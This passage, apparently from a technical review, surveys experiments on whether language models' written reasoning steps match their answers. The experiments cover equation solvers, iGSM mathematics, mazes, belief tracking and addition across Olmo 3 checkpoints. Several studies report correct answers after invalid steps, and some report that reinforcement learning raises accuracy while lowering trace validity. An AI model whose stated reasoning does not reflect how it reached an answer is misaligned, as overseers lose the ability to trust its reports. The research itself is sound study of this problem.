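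Reliance on the latest equation explains part of this fragility. If the k = 1 model miswrites the unexpected equation, it will probably carry the error through to the answer. But the unexpected equation is also harder to write. When the program divides 64 = −12x − 44 by 5, the model must produce 64/5 = −12x/5 − 44/5, but the researchers had deliberately kept very large fractions out of the training problems. The k = ∞ model never has to write such an equation. The worked solutions also contained no random detours, so a k = 1 model trained on some might lose much less accuracy.

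### Right answers after wrong operations

The researchers measured derivation accuracy to check the reasoning as well as the answer. A program applies the operations the model named, in order, to the original equation. The derivation is correct if these operations lead to the solved form and the model's answer is also right. This check is weaker than full trace validity because the program ignores the equations the model wrote.

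Suppose a model lists "subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 12, divide by 2" for the equation above and answers 10. The answer is right, but the operations lead to x + 1/2 = 21/2, so the derivation fails.

At k = 1, the share of correct answers with wrong operations never exceeded 3%, whatever the rate of insertion. For the k = ∞ model, Nadgir and colleagues give 16.6% without insertions and up to 35% with them. (Small models trained from scratch can also reach correct answers through invalid traces.)

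The figures for k = ∞ may understate how often wrong operations precede correct answers. If 35% of the model's 428 correct answers at p = 0.3 had wrong operations, at least 278 had correct ones, which is more than the k = 1 model's total of 190 correct answers. Yet the researchers report that derivation accuracy falls as k increases at every value of p. The results are consistent if the percentages are shares of all 1,000 problems. In that case, wrong operations precede about 28% of the k = ∞ model's correct answers without insertions. With insertions, the share is about 82% if the 35% figure is for p = 0.3.

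Either way, the k = ∞ model's steps are only loosely connected to its answers. A user who checked the steps would often find an error even when the answer was correct, and could not safely continue the work from them.

### Repair, or a new answer from the problem?

The k = ∞ model might withstand insertions because it corrects for them, or because it takes its answer from the original problem and makes little use of its own steps. Nadgir and colleagues tested two ways it could correct for them.

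Ignored accuracy is derivation accuracy after the program deletes the inserted operations, and it would be high if the model reasoned without using them. Replaced accuracy is derivation accuracy after the program replaces each inserted operation with the operation at that position in the standard solution, and it would be high if the model continued as though it had written the correct step.

For example, suppose "add 5" takes the place of "divide by −4" as the second operation. A model that skips the insertion continues with "divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2", which counts as correct under ignored accuracy. A model that treats the insertion as the missing division continues with "subtract 13, divide by 2", which counts as correct under replaced accuracy.

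Both measures fell as k increased, as derivation accuracy did. Final-answer accuracy did not follow this trend and was highest at k = ∞ when the program inserted operations. So the robust answers do not generally come from a sound derivation with the insertion removed or replaced. The similar figures on undisturbed problems, 58.7% and 56.4%, also suggest that the k = ∞ model gets most of its answers by re-solving the original problem in one go.

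The researchers call this pattern recognition, meaning that the model maps the whole problem to an answer using regularities from training. Their measurements don't establish this, because a model that carried out the arithmetic one step at a time in its activations would give the same results.

The k = ∞ model doesn't completely ignore its steps either. Its accuracy fell from 58.7% to about 47% at p = 0.2 and 43% at p = 0.3. If it had worked only from the problem, its accuracy should have stayed near 56%, the level of the model with no steps to disturb. But the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it used the inserted operations, because unfamiliar text alone may reduce accuracy somewhat. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), which alters reasoning models' own chains partway through, found that changes of style alone can impair recovery.

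To recover at intermediate values of k, a model must combine the original problem with the list of operations. Re-solving the problem is not enough, because an equation counts as a recovery only if it agrees with every operation so far, including the random ones. These models still use their written text, but they rely less on the last equation in it.

Nadgir and colleagues recommend training with a moderate frequency of written states to balance accuracy and robustness. However, a model that recovers more readily from wrong equations may also be more likely to undo a user's deliberate corrections.

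### Tracking beliefs in stories

The same researchers fine-tuned the same model on short stories in which people move between rooms, put objects into containers and tell each other things. In a simplified example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves. Julia then moves it to a leather pouch. The question is where Nicholas will look for the harmonica, and the answer is the canvas bag, because he didn't see Julia move it. The test stories each have 20 actions and several objects to follow.

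One version restated each line of the story and then gave the current state, including what Nicholas believed. Another restated each line and added only a note on what had just changed, such as "Nicholas left the hostel dorm; still there: Julia". This second version controls for length, since a model might do better because it writes more. A third included only the events that affected the answer.

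| Training traces | Accuracy | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| State after every line | 86.6% | 852 |
| Key events only | 69.4% | 38 |
| Note of each change (control) | 43.8% | 648 |

Length doesn't explain the advantage, even though the control traces are about a quarter shorter than the state traces. The shortest traces did much better than the control. Accuracy also fell as the model wrote states less often, until it was no better than with no reasoning.

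However, the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the state. About three-quarters of the questions have only two possible answers, and most of the others have three, so random guessing would score about 46%. The control model scored close to this, which suggests that it had failed to learn the task from its 375 training stories. The written states also include only the people and objects relevant to the question, so they teach the model what to select as well as how to keep track of it. Even the traces with key events include a kind of state, because each event ends with the answer so far.

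These results concern accuracy on undisturbed stories. They support the finding that frequent states help a model solve a task, but the evidence that the model carries errors forward comes from the equations.

### Other models and tasks

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, found a similar benefit with reinforcement learning. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B to solve logic puzzles from the starting position and a list of its own moves, much like a k = ∞ trace. They trained another to solve them from only the current position, updated after each move. The current-position version solved 76.1% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban, against 2.5% for the move-list version. The scores were 75.0% and 0.2% in Futoshiki, a number puzzle, and 97.1% and 92.3% in Sudoku. Because the current-position version received no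 earlier history, its scores don't show whether it would use a supplied state over the original problem if given both.

Nadgir and colleagues also looked for this kind of local dependence in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which they did not fine-tune. With thinking mode on, they let each model see only the prompt and its most recent tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model kept 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K with a window of 70 tokens, although its correct solutions ran to nearly 1,000. It needed 400 tokens for MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and 900 for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. When the researchers replaced the recent tokens with the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random, the model kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its usual accuracy on the three benchmarks, respectively. The recent text evidently contained most of what the model needed to continue. But the model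 could still read the original problem, and the researchers did not alter the recent text, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have carried a planted error through to its answer or corrected it.

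## School mathematics and mazes: correct answers after invalid steps

Nadgir and colleagues' fine-tuned equation solvers often gave right answers after wrong operations, but the program that checked those operations did not examine the equations the models wrote. A stricter check needs problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, took such problems from iGSM, a synthetic school-mathematics benchmark that Tian Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025. They trained small GPT-2-like models, each with 124 million parameters, from scratch and only on iGSM problems and worked solutions.

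### How a program checks each step

One of the problems contains four facts, reworded here:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so counting starts again at 0 after 22, and 21 + 18 = 16. The correct trace has five steps.

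| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z = A × m = 14 |

The program checks that every name used in a calculation was defined earlier, that each step uses exactly the quantities it depends on in the problem, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the requested quantity. A trace that passes all four checks is valid. The program separately compares the answer with the true value.

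The check on dependencies catches mistakes that leave every number unchanged. Puduppully and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a trace with m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. A and Q are both 21, so m is still 16 and the answer is still 14, but the step uses the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands. The mistake would matter if an experimenter edited the state. If Q were changed to 5, the correct formula would give m = 5 + 18 = 0 (mod 23), but the wrong one would still give 16.

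The program does not check how a step combines its quantities. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones per lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones per crocodile. The trace passed, although the answer was 22 instead of 20.

### Longer problems

Puduppully and colleagues first trained a model on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces without unnecessary steps. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems of each length.

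| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

A correct answer was thus good evidence of a valid trace on problems of familiar length, but much weaker on longer ones. The reverse inference was more reliable, since 94% of valid traces still ended in the correct answer at 23 operations.

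Doubling the amount of training made little difference. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy stayed at about 58%, and 29% of the correct answers still had invalid traces. A second model with the original amount of training solved only 47% of these problems, but about 32% of its correct answers had invalid traces, almost the same share as before.

Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 366 had a fault that a program could find without referring to the problem, usually text it could not parse. None of the 750 had an arithmetic error. The other 384 (51.2%) passed all the syntactic and arithmetic checks and failed only when the program compared them with the facts in the problem.

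### How an answer survives a wrong step

In 377 of the 384 traces that looked sound, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer survived in several ways:

- **Same value (234 traces):** the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, or the step gave the right result anyway.
- **Multiplication by zero (119 traces):** the step gave a wrong value, which a later step multiplied by zero.
- **Matching answer (20 traces):** the wrong value affected the last steps, but the answer still came out right.
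- **Unused value (4 traces):** no later step used the wrong value.

An error can cancel out, as in one problem about national parks. The trace gave the number of animals in one park as 15 instead of 6. The next step added 5 to this number, and the last step multiplied the difference between the two numbers by 9. That difference is 5 whatever the first number is, so the answer was correct.

Such luck is more likely because there are only 23 possible answers. About 15% of problems have the answer 0, since a single zero can make a whole chain of multiplications equal 0. Fewer wrong steps would lead to correct answers in ordinary arithmetic with larger numbers, so 31.6% is a poor guide to the rate in other tasks. Multiplication by zero would also undermine a test of whether a model reuses a supplied state, because a wrong state could not change the answer.

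Puduppully and colleagues stress that an invalid trace does not show what the model computed internally. A model that wrote A instead of Q may still have used the right quantity in its activations, or it may have found the answer by some other calculation, but the trace is invalid in both cases.

General-purpose models can also reach a right answer in other ways. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected traces from ten existing models, including Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, which had to answer questions step by step using only the passages in the prompt. Human annotators judged whether the passages supported each of the 2,044 steps in 437 traces. *GRACE* calls a step unfaithful if the passages do not support it, whether or not the step reflects the model's internal computation.

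Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The share was 47.3% for logic questions and 51.6% for questions that combined facts from several passages. The researchers chose traces on which three judging models had disagreed, so these percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Pham and colleagues describe two ways in which a correct answer followed an invalid step. In one, the model used remembered knowledge as a shortcut. A question asked for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. Qwen3.5-27B wrote that the club, IF Brommapojkarna, is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, which is true but not stated in the passages it was given. It then correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. If the passages had been changed to place the club in another city, a model that relied on its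 memory would still have answered Arlanda.

The other case is self-correction. Under the principle in one question, a seller commits fraud by calling an item sound while knowing that it is defective. Wilton sold a bicycle with bad brakes but knew very little about its condition. Qwen3-8B first wrote that his case fitted the description of fraud. In the next step, it wrote that the principle requires knowledge of the defect, and it then chose the right answer. A count of traces with a wrong step includes both cases, although only the second trace contains the reasoning that supports its answer.

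### Training on the wrong traces

If models can reach right answers after wrong steps, they may not need valid steps in training either. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training models on problems with correct answers but damaged traces. For one model, they paired each problem with the trace from another. For others, they scrambled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. The label "10% shuffled" refers to the intended share of sentences, but the scrambled part covered 21% of the tokens because it always ended at the end of a sentence.

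The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on swapped or shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace. The swapped-trace model still solved 82% of problems of the lengths it had trained on, mainly because most of these were short. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than any in training, it did little better than a program that always answers 0.

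Training on swapped traces did not help here, since the model trained without traces did better on short problems and about as well on long ones. In two examples, the swapped-trace model correctly answered 11 to a question about the bones of a shark and 7 to a question about the animals in a newt enclosure, but both traces were about canned peas and ended in 0. The traces contained nothing the model could use, so it must have worked out the answers from the problems.

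Shuffled traces were much more useful. With 10% shuffling, the model was as accurate as the one trained on valid traces, even on long problems. With 30% shuffling, it solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces. One likely reason is that a scrambled block still contains intermediate values. In one trace, two of the readable steps used the correct values 13 and 22 from the block. In another, the model should have used 19 but used 5, which led to a wrong answer.

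The second trace looks like continuation from a wrong state, even though no reader could follow the block of text that contained that state. But such examples do not prove that the later steps depended on the block, because Puduppully and colleagues did not change values inside it to see whether the later steps changed to match.

### Why irrelevant traces help in mazes

Swapped traces had a very different effect in an earlier experiment on mazes. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, later revised), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. Each training trace recorded a search by A*, which always explores next the candidate cell with the lowest sum of its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. A program replayed each trace the models generated and rejected it if, for example, the search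 entered a wall or explored a cell that was not on the list of candidates.

On mazes without loops, a model trained only on solutions found a correct path in 10.0% of cases. Training with correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped traces to 83.3%. On grids with randomly placed walls, the model trained on correct traces scored 56.2% and the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%. The models trained on swapped traces again wrote no valid traces.

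Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ between the tasks because longer school problems require more calculations in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes only change the layout of a fixed-size grid. Intermediate results matter more when the model cannot complete the calculation without writing them down. This explanation fits the results, but neither experiment varied only the number of sequential calculations.

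Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. A small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy, but a large share raised it again, sometimes above that of models trained only on correct traces. They suggest that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness. They report largely similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, so the effect of swapped traces does not seem limited to models trained from scratch.

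Even with correct training traces, the share of valid traces fell as mazes became harder. In a test with traces of controlled length, 87.9% of correct paths had valid traces when the search was no longer than those in training, compared with 51.8% for the longest searches, which is close to the pattern in school mathematics.

### Asking a different question about the same facts

Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only the quantities that the question requires. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that the models plan which quantities they will need, but the training traces also contained no unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of the traces it generated were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training.

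The training questions also weakened the evidence for planning, because every one asked for the quantity at the end of the chain, on which no other quantity depended. A model that always worked towards the end of the chain would look as though it had selected the steps the question needed.

To separate these explanations, Puduppully and colleagues kept the facts of each problem but asked about a randomly chosen quantity. In the manatee problem, the new question might be how many salivary glands each manatee has, which takes only the first three steps to answer. A model that works towards the end of the chain would also calculate the organs per manatee and the organs per salt marsh.

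They did this with ordinary problems and with a wider set that contained more irrelevant facts. The table shows results for problems generated with 20 operations. The last column includes only problems the model answered correctly.

| Problems | Question | Accuracy | Traces with unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary | New | 86.9% | 3.7% |
| Wider | Original | 67.6% | 1.3% |
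| Wider | New | 76.3% | 9.6% |

Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary steps belonged to the chain for the original question, although that chain contained only 18–28% of the unneeded quantities, so the steps were not a random selection. In the manatee problem, this would mean calculating the two organ totals but almost never the walruses.

These extra steps can be correct. In one example, the original question was about the bones of a mahi-mahi, and the new one was about the animals in an aviary. The model's trace included four steps that only the original question needed, such as calculating the number of bones in a salmon. Every step followed from the facts and the final answer was right, so the trace passed as valid.

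The model's prompt contained only the new question, so it could not have copied the extra steps from an earlier solution. They came from how the facts were arranged, combined with a tendency, learned in training, to work towards the end of the chain. So if a user changes a question and the model still performs steps for the old one, those steps alone do not show that it reused its earlier work.

When the question changed, more than 90% of the correct traces still contained no unnecessary steps, even in the wider problems, so the model mostly adapted to the new question. Puduppully and colleagues' conclusion that the model's ability to avoid unnecessary steps breaks down is therefore too strong. But the count leaves out wrong answers, some of which may come from runs in which the model worked towards the old target and gave its value. For ordinary problems generated with 15 operations, accuracy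 fell from 98.8% on the original questions to 89.6% on the new ones.

### How the match between steps and answers changes in training

The link between steps and answers can also change during training. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) measured this link in 12-layer models, also similar to GPT-2, that they trained from scratch. The models learned facts about invented entities, such as their heights, and solved problems that combined these facts. In one task, comparison, a model listed the heights of three people and then named the tallest. The test problems used entities that had appeared in training only in individual facts, not in problems.

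The researchers define the unfaithfulness gap as

final-answer accuracy − full-sequence accuracy.

Full-sequence accuracy counts an output as correct only if both the trace and the answer are correct. If 60% of a model's outputs had the right answer and 45% had both the right answer and a correct trace, the gap between answer accuracy and full-sequence accuracy would be 15 percentage points.

The gap was close to zero early in training, when the models could produce neither correct traces nor correct answers. It grew to a peak as the models gave more correct answers without the correct steps, then closed late in training. On tasks with more entities, the gap peaked higher and took longer to close. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models found a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the written procedure.

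Guessing may account for part of the gap. A model that has learned only to name one of the three people will be right a third of the time, whatever heights it lists. If guessing were the only cause, the peak should have shrunk when there were more people to choose from, but it grew, though a longer list also gives the trace more chances to contain an error. The gap in the sorting task is harder to interpret because partly correct orders earned partial credit as answers, which could widen the gap even if no answer was fully correct.

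The gap also doesn't count correct steps that lead to a wrong answer. In a task where the trained models had to find the one entity that met two conditions, they got 93% of the intermediate steps right but only 1% of the answers. Because so few answers were correct, the gap could not exceed one percentage point.

Further training can make a model's answers more accurate while making its steps valid less often. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model trained on grids with random walls, its accuracy on such grids rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, this share stayed at about 97–98% on similar mazes.

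Pham and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy but lowered the average share of steps that a judging model rated as supported by the passages, from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for supported steps raised the share to 74.6%, and accuracy also rose slightly. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the share rose only slightly, from 77.3% to 77.7% with the answer reward and 78.7% with both rewards. The same judging model had helped label the data for the step reward, so part of the improvement may come from learning to write steps that this model rates as supported.

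## Addition: who writes the steps and who reads them

When a model becomes more accurate after further training, it may be writing better steps, using its steps better, or both. A test in which each model reads only its own steps cannot distinguish these possibilities. Dalton distinguished them by having three checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct read each other's steps for sums of numbers with two, four or six digits.

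### The carry as a known state

The state after each column of a sum includes the carry, as in the earlier example of 47 + 38. The columns of 2,748 + 1,586 work out as follows, from right to left.

| Column | Calculation | Digit written | Carry to the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 6 = 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Thousands | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 |

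For a column with digits a and b and incoming carry c, the written digit is (a + b + c) mod 10, and the outgoing carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) treats the carry as a state in the same way.

The carry also gives a precise counterfactual target. If the carry into the hundreds column were 0, that column would give 7 + 5 = 12. The written digit would change from 3 to 2, the outgoing carry would still be 1, and the answer would be 4,234 instead of 4,334. (When the two digits in a column add up to 9, a different incoming carry also changes the outgoing one, so the change spreads to the left.)

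### Three checkpoints of one model

The supervised checkpoint follows supervised fine-tuning, the preference checkpoint follows preference training, and the final checkpoint follows reinforcement learning. They scored 65.1%, 79.6% and 87.3% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, according to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025).

The stages differ in more than the training method. The developers began the supervised stage from a sister model already trained on long reasoning traces. For many of the preference pairs, they took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They ran reinforcement learning from two preference-trained candidates, then chose the final checkpoint by its scores, the length of its answers and informal trials. The final checkpoint may therefore not have come from the published preference checkpoint.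 A difference between two checkpoints could come from the data or from this selection as easily as from the training method.

Dalton first compared each checkpoint's accuracy when it gave only the answer and when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy from 79.1% to 84.1% for the supervised checkpoint and from 86.9% to 93.1% for the final one, but lowered it from 83.3% to 80.8% for the preference checkpoint. Only the final checkpoint's gain was statistically significant. On the 290 problems that allow a direct comparison, the final checkpoint's gain was 3.8 points larger than the supervised checkpoint's, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 9.7, so the two gains may not differ.

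These percentages exclude every problem on which a checkpoint failed to finish either response within 2,048 tokens. This matters most for the final checkpoint, which sometimes kept reasoning without reaching an answer. It finished both responses on only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems, while the supervised checkpoint finished both on 127. If every excluded problem counted as a failure, accuracy with reasoning would be about 84% for the supervised checkpoint and 71% for the final one. Dalton treats failure to finish separately, so the findings below apply only to the final checkpoint's completed traces.

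### Exchanging the traces

For the crossover experiment, Dalton used 77 problems on which all three checkpoints had written a complete trace, 45 with four-digit numbers and 32 with six-digit numbers. Each checkpoint received every trace, including its own, by teacher forcing and then gave a final answer. This made nine combinations of writer and reader.

The three readers were about equally accurate when given traces from the same writer. All three were more accurate with traces from the final checkpoint than with traces from either of the other two. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how useful the model's traces were much more than how well it could use a trace it was given.

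A smaller crossover shows this in more detail, using only the supervised and final checkpoints on 64 two-digit and 36 four-digit problems. Dalton also stopped each trace after one-third and two-thirds of its length and asked for the answer immediately. The table gives the log probability of the reader producing the correct answer, where values closer to zero mean a higher probability.

| Writer | Reader | Log probability, one-third | Log probability, two-thirds | Log probability, whole trace | Accuracy, two-thirds | Accuracy, whole trace |
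|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | −3.672 | −6.833 | −1.177 | 19% | 89% |
| Final | Supervised | −4.678 | −6.229 | −0.915 | 22% | 96% |
| Supervised | Final | −6.355 | −9.882 | −1.199 | 20% | 91% |
| Final | Final | −8.001 | −10.162 | −1.003 | 17% | 95% |

Replacing a trace written by the supervised checkpoint with one written by the final checkpoint raised accuracy by 7 points when the supervised checkpoint was the reader and by 4 points when the final checkpoint was. The confidence interval for this 3-point difference includes zero, so the final checkpoint had no detectable advantage in reading its own traces.

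"Useful" is a relative term here. With no trace at all, the supervised checkpoint solved 99% of these problems and the final one 98%, so even the better traces did slight harm. Cutting a trace short did far more. After two-thirds of a trace, the readers gave the right answer in about a fifth of cases, although they could solve nearly every problem alone. Dalton found the same dip with the 77 harder problems, and suggests that an unfinished trace draws the reader towards intermediate numbers. (Letting another model finish the reasoning is a different test from demanding an answer at the point of interruption.)

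### Calculating, checking or copying

The readers were about as accurate as the traces. The supervised checkpoint's traces ended in the correct answer 90 times, and the two readers were right on 89 and 91 problems. The final checkpoint's traces ended correctly 97 times, and the readers were right on 96 and 95. The final checkpoint's traces may therefore have been more useful mainly because fewer of them contained a mistake.

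The supervised checkpoint's ten wrong traces are more informative than the correct ones, because both readers could solve those ten problems without help. After reading the wrong traces, the supervised checkpoint repeated its wrong answer on all ten problems. The final checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on seven and answered the other three correctly. The traces clearly influenced both readers, but a difference of three problems is too small to show that reinforcement learning made the model better at repair.

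This still falls short of evidence for faithful continuation. Dalton removed the final answer, but the last lines of a trace often contain the total already, and by then the reader may have little left to calculate. A reader could reach the same answer in three ways:

- It could calculate the remaining steps from the digits and carries in the trace.
- It could solve the sum itself and use the trace as a check.
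- It could copy a total that the trace already contains.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, show how much copying can contribute. They gave four open reasoning-tuned models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's trace and made them answer immediately. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace contained the answer. (This counts only runs in which the stronger model was right and the reader was right at least once.)

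The same experiment is a reason for caution about the similarity among Dalton's readers, because it shows that readers of very different ability can look alike when they only need to find the answer. Working alone, the four models solved between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems. When they were given traces from one of the stronger models, their accuracies were almost the same as one another at every trace length. The readers did differ on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions depend more on knowledge, and there 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the trace had revealed the answer.

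Dalton's readers are also successive versions of a single model, so it is unsurprising that they respond similarly to the same text. *CoT-X* (2025) compared eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models of different sizes as writers and readers. Traces worked better between models of the same family, and the smallest readers were sensitive to the quality and format of the traces they received.

To distinguish calculation from the other two possibilities, an experimenter would need to change a carry and remove everything that depends on it. For 2,748 + 1,586, the altered trace could give the last two digits as 34 and the carry into the hundreds column as 0, then stop. A reader that calculates from this state would answer 4,234, while one that checks it against the problem or re-solves the sum would answer 4,334. In a second version, the experimenter could add a false total, such as 4,934, from a supposed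 earlier attempt. An answer of 4,934 would suggest copying.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a test of this kind on multiplication and on dynamic programming, in which each result builds on smaller results. The experimenters replaced intermediate values in the text and checked whether the final result changed as expected. It often did, though less often in multiplication. Some failures were errors in copying or adding partial results. Others occurred because the model took a shortcut that did not need the written value, usually when one of the numbers was 0 or 1.

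### Hiding parts of a trace

Dalton also tested which statements in a trace matter by hiding them from the reader. A language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Following a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), Dalton blocked attention in every layer of the network to one statement, so that later tokens could not draw on it directly. Dalton kept the rest of the trace fixed and measured how much the model's predictions for the later tokens changed.

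The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the normal probability of each possible next token and Q its probability with the statement hidden, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of

P · log(P / Q).

Suppose the model normally gives the digit 3 a probability of 90% and the digit 2 a probability of 10%. If hiding a carry changes both probabilities to 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. A statement's importance is its largest average effect on any one later statement or on the answer.

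Statements that apply a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", had higher importance in the preference and final checkpoints than in the supervised one. Formatting and repetitions of the question had low importance in all three. The preference checkpoint had high importance scores but the lowest accuracy when reasoning step by step, so higher importance did not imply higher accuracy. Hiding a statement could change the predictions considerably without making the original answer less likely.

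Higher importance may partly reflect more confident predictions. The same disturbance produces a larger divergence in a model that gives most of the probability to one token. Olmo 3's developers found that preference training made the sister model's predictions more concentrated. The preference and final checkpoints also reacted more strongly to hidden text in general. When Dalton hid any statement, the next one diverged by an average of 0.75 for the supervised checkpoint, 1.32 for the preference checkpoint and 1.42 for the final one.

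The pattern was weaker in subtraction, where borrows replace carries. The preference and final checkpoints again scored higher overall, but statements about borrows did not stand out as those about carries had. The most important group was headings such as "Step 3: Subtract the tens place". The reliance on written carries may therefore be specific to addition, but the evidence is thin because only 10 of the 2,783 subtraction statements applied a borrow, while 195 of the 5,598 addition statements applied a carry.

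### Why one hidden carry made little difference

The importance scores come from fixed traces, so Dalton also had the checkpoints write their own continuations with part of the text hidden. All three checkpoints started from the same partial traces, which the final checkpoint had written for 51 four-digit problems. The main measure was how often the digit in the affected column changed, among problems that the checkpoint reading the trace solved when nothing was hidden.

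Hiding only the statement that applied the carry changed this digit only slightly more often than hiding a random statement did. The carry was still available nearby. In the example above, a reader that cannot see "7 + 5 + 1 = 13" can still see the previous statement, "4 + 8 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1". Even if the words "carry 1" were missing, the reader could work out the carry from the written digit. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out, a correct answer digit and the two digits above it determine the next carry. Here 4 + 8 is 12, so a written 3 means the column received a carry and came to 13.

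Dalton therefore hid both the statement that computed the carry and the one that applied it. This disrupted the final checkpoint significantly more than hiding a random pair of statements. It also disrupted the supervised checkpoint more, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers.

| Reader | Nothing hidden | Random pair hidden | Carry pair hidden |
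|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 92.9 | 89.3 | 57.1 |
| Preference | 78.6 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Final | 92.9 | 78.6 | 53.6 |

These figures do not suggest that the final checkpoint depended more on the written carry than the supervised one did. Hiding the carry pair lowered the supervised checkpoint's score by 32 points more than hiding a random pair did, and the final checkpoint's by 25 points more. The sample is also small. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 28, so these results probably come from only about half of the 51 problems.

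The lost carry is not the only possible cause of the errors. A statement such as "write 3, carry 1" also contains a digit of the answer, which the reader needs to put the total together. Hiding the pair did change digits in other columns, and it also made the preference and final checkpoints less likely to finish normally. *Thought Anchors* cautions more generally that a model with blocked attention is processing input unlike anything in its training. The experiment shows that the hidden text was hard to do without, but it cannot show that a reader would have followed a different carry, because it has no counterfactual target.

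### Decoding a carry and changing it

A carry might also exist in the model's activations, whether or not the model writes it down. To look for it, Dalton trained linear probes, classifiers that predict a value from a weighted sum of activations. The table shows their average accuracy across all 32 layers, in percent. The baseline is the accuracy from always guessing the most common value.

| Value and position | Baseline | Supervised | Final |
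|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry, end of prompt | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Incoming carry, two-thirds through the trace | 57.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Outgoing carry, end of prompt | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Outgoing carry, two-thirds through the trace | 54.8 | 58.0 | 57.1 |
| Answer digit, end of prompt | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| Answer digit, two-thirds through the trace | 25.2 | 19.4 | 20.6 |

At the end of the prompt, the probes could partly recover the carries, about equally well in both checkpoints. Part of this success may come from digit size, since large digits make a carry more likely. Two-thirds of the way through the trace, the probes did little better than the baseline.

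The activations may have contained the answer digits even though the probes failed to recover them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic, while other kinds of probe recovered the model's output with high accuracy. Dalton also had few training examples, with only 17 completed traces from the final checkpoint for the leftmost columns of six-digit sums.

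A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count easily, but changing those activations had little effect on it.

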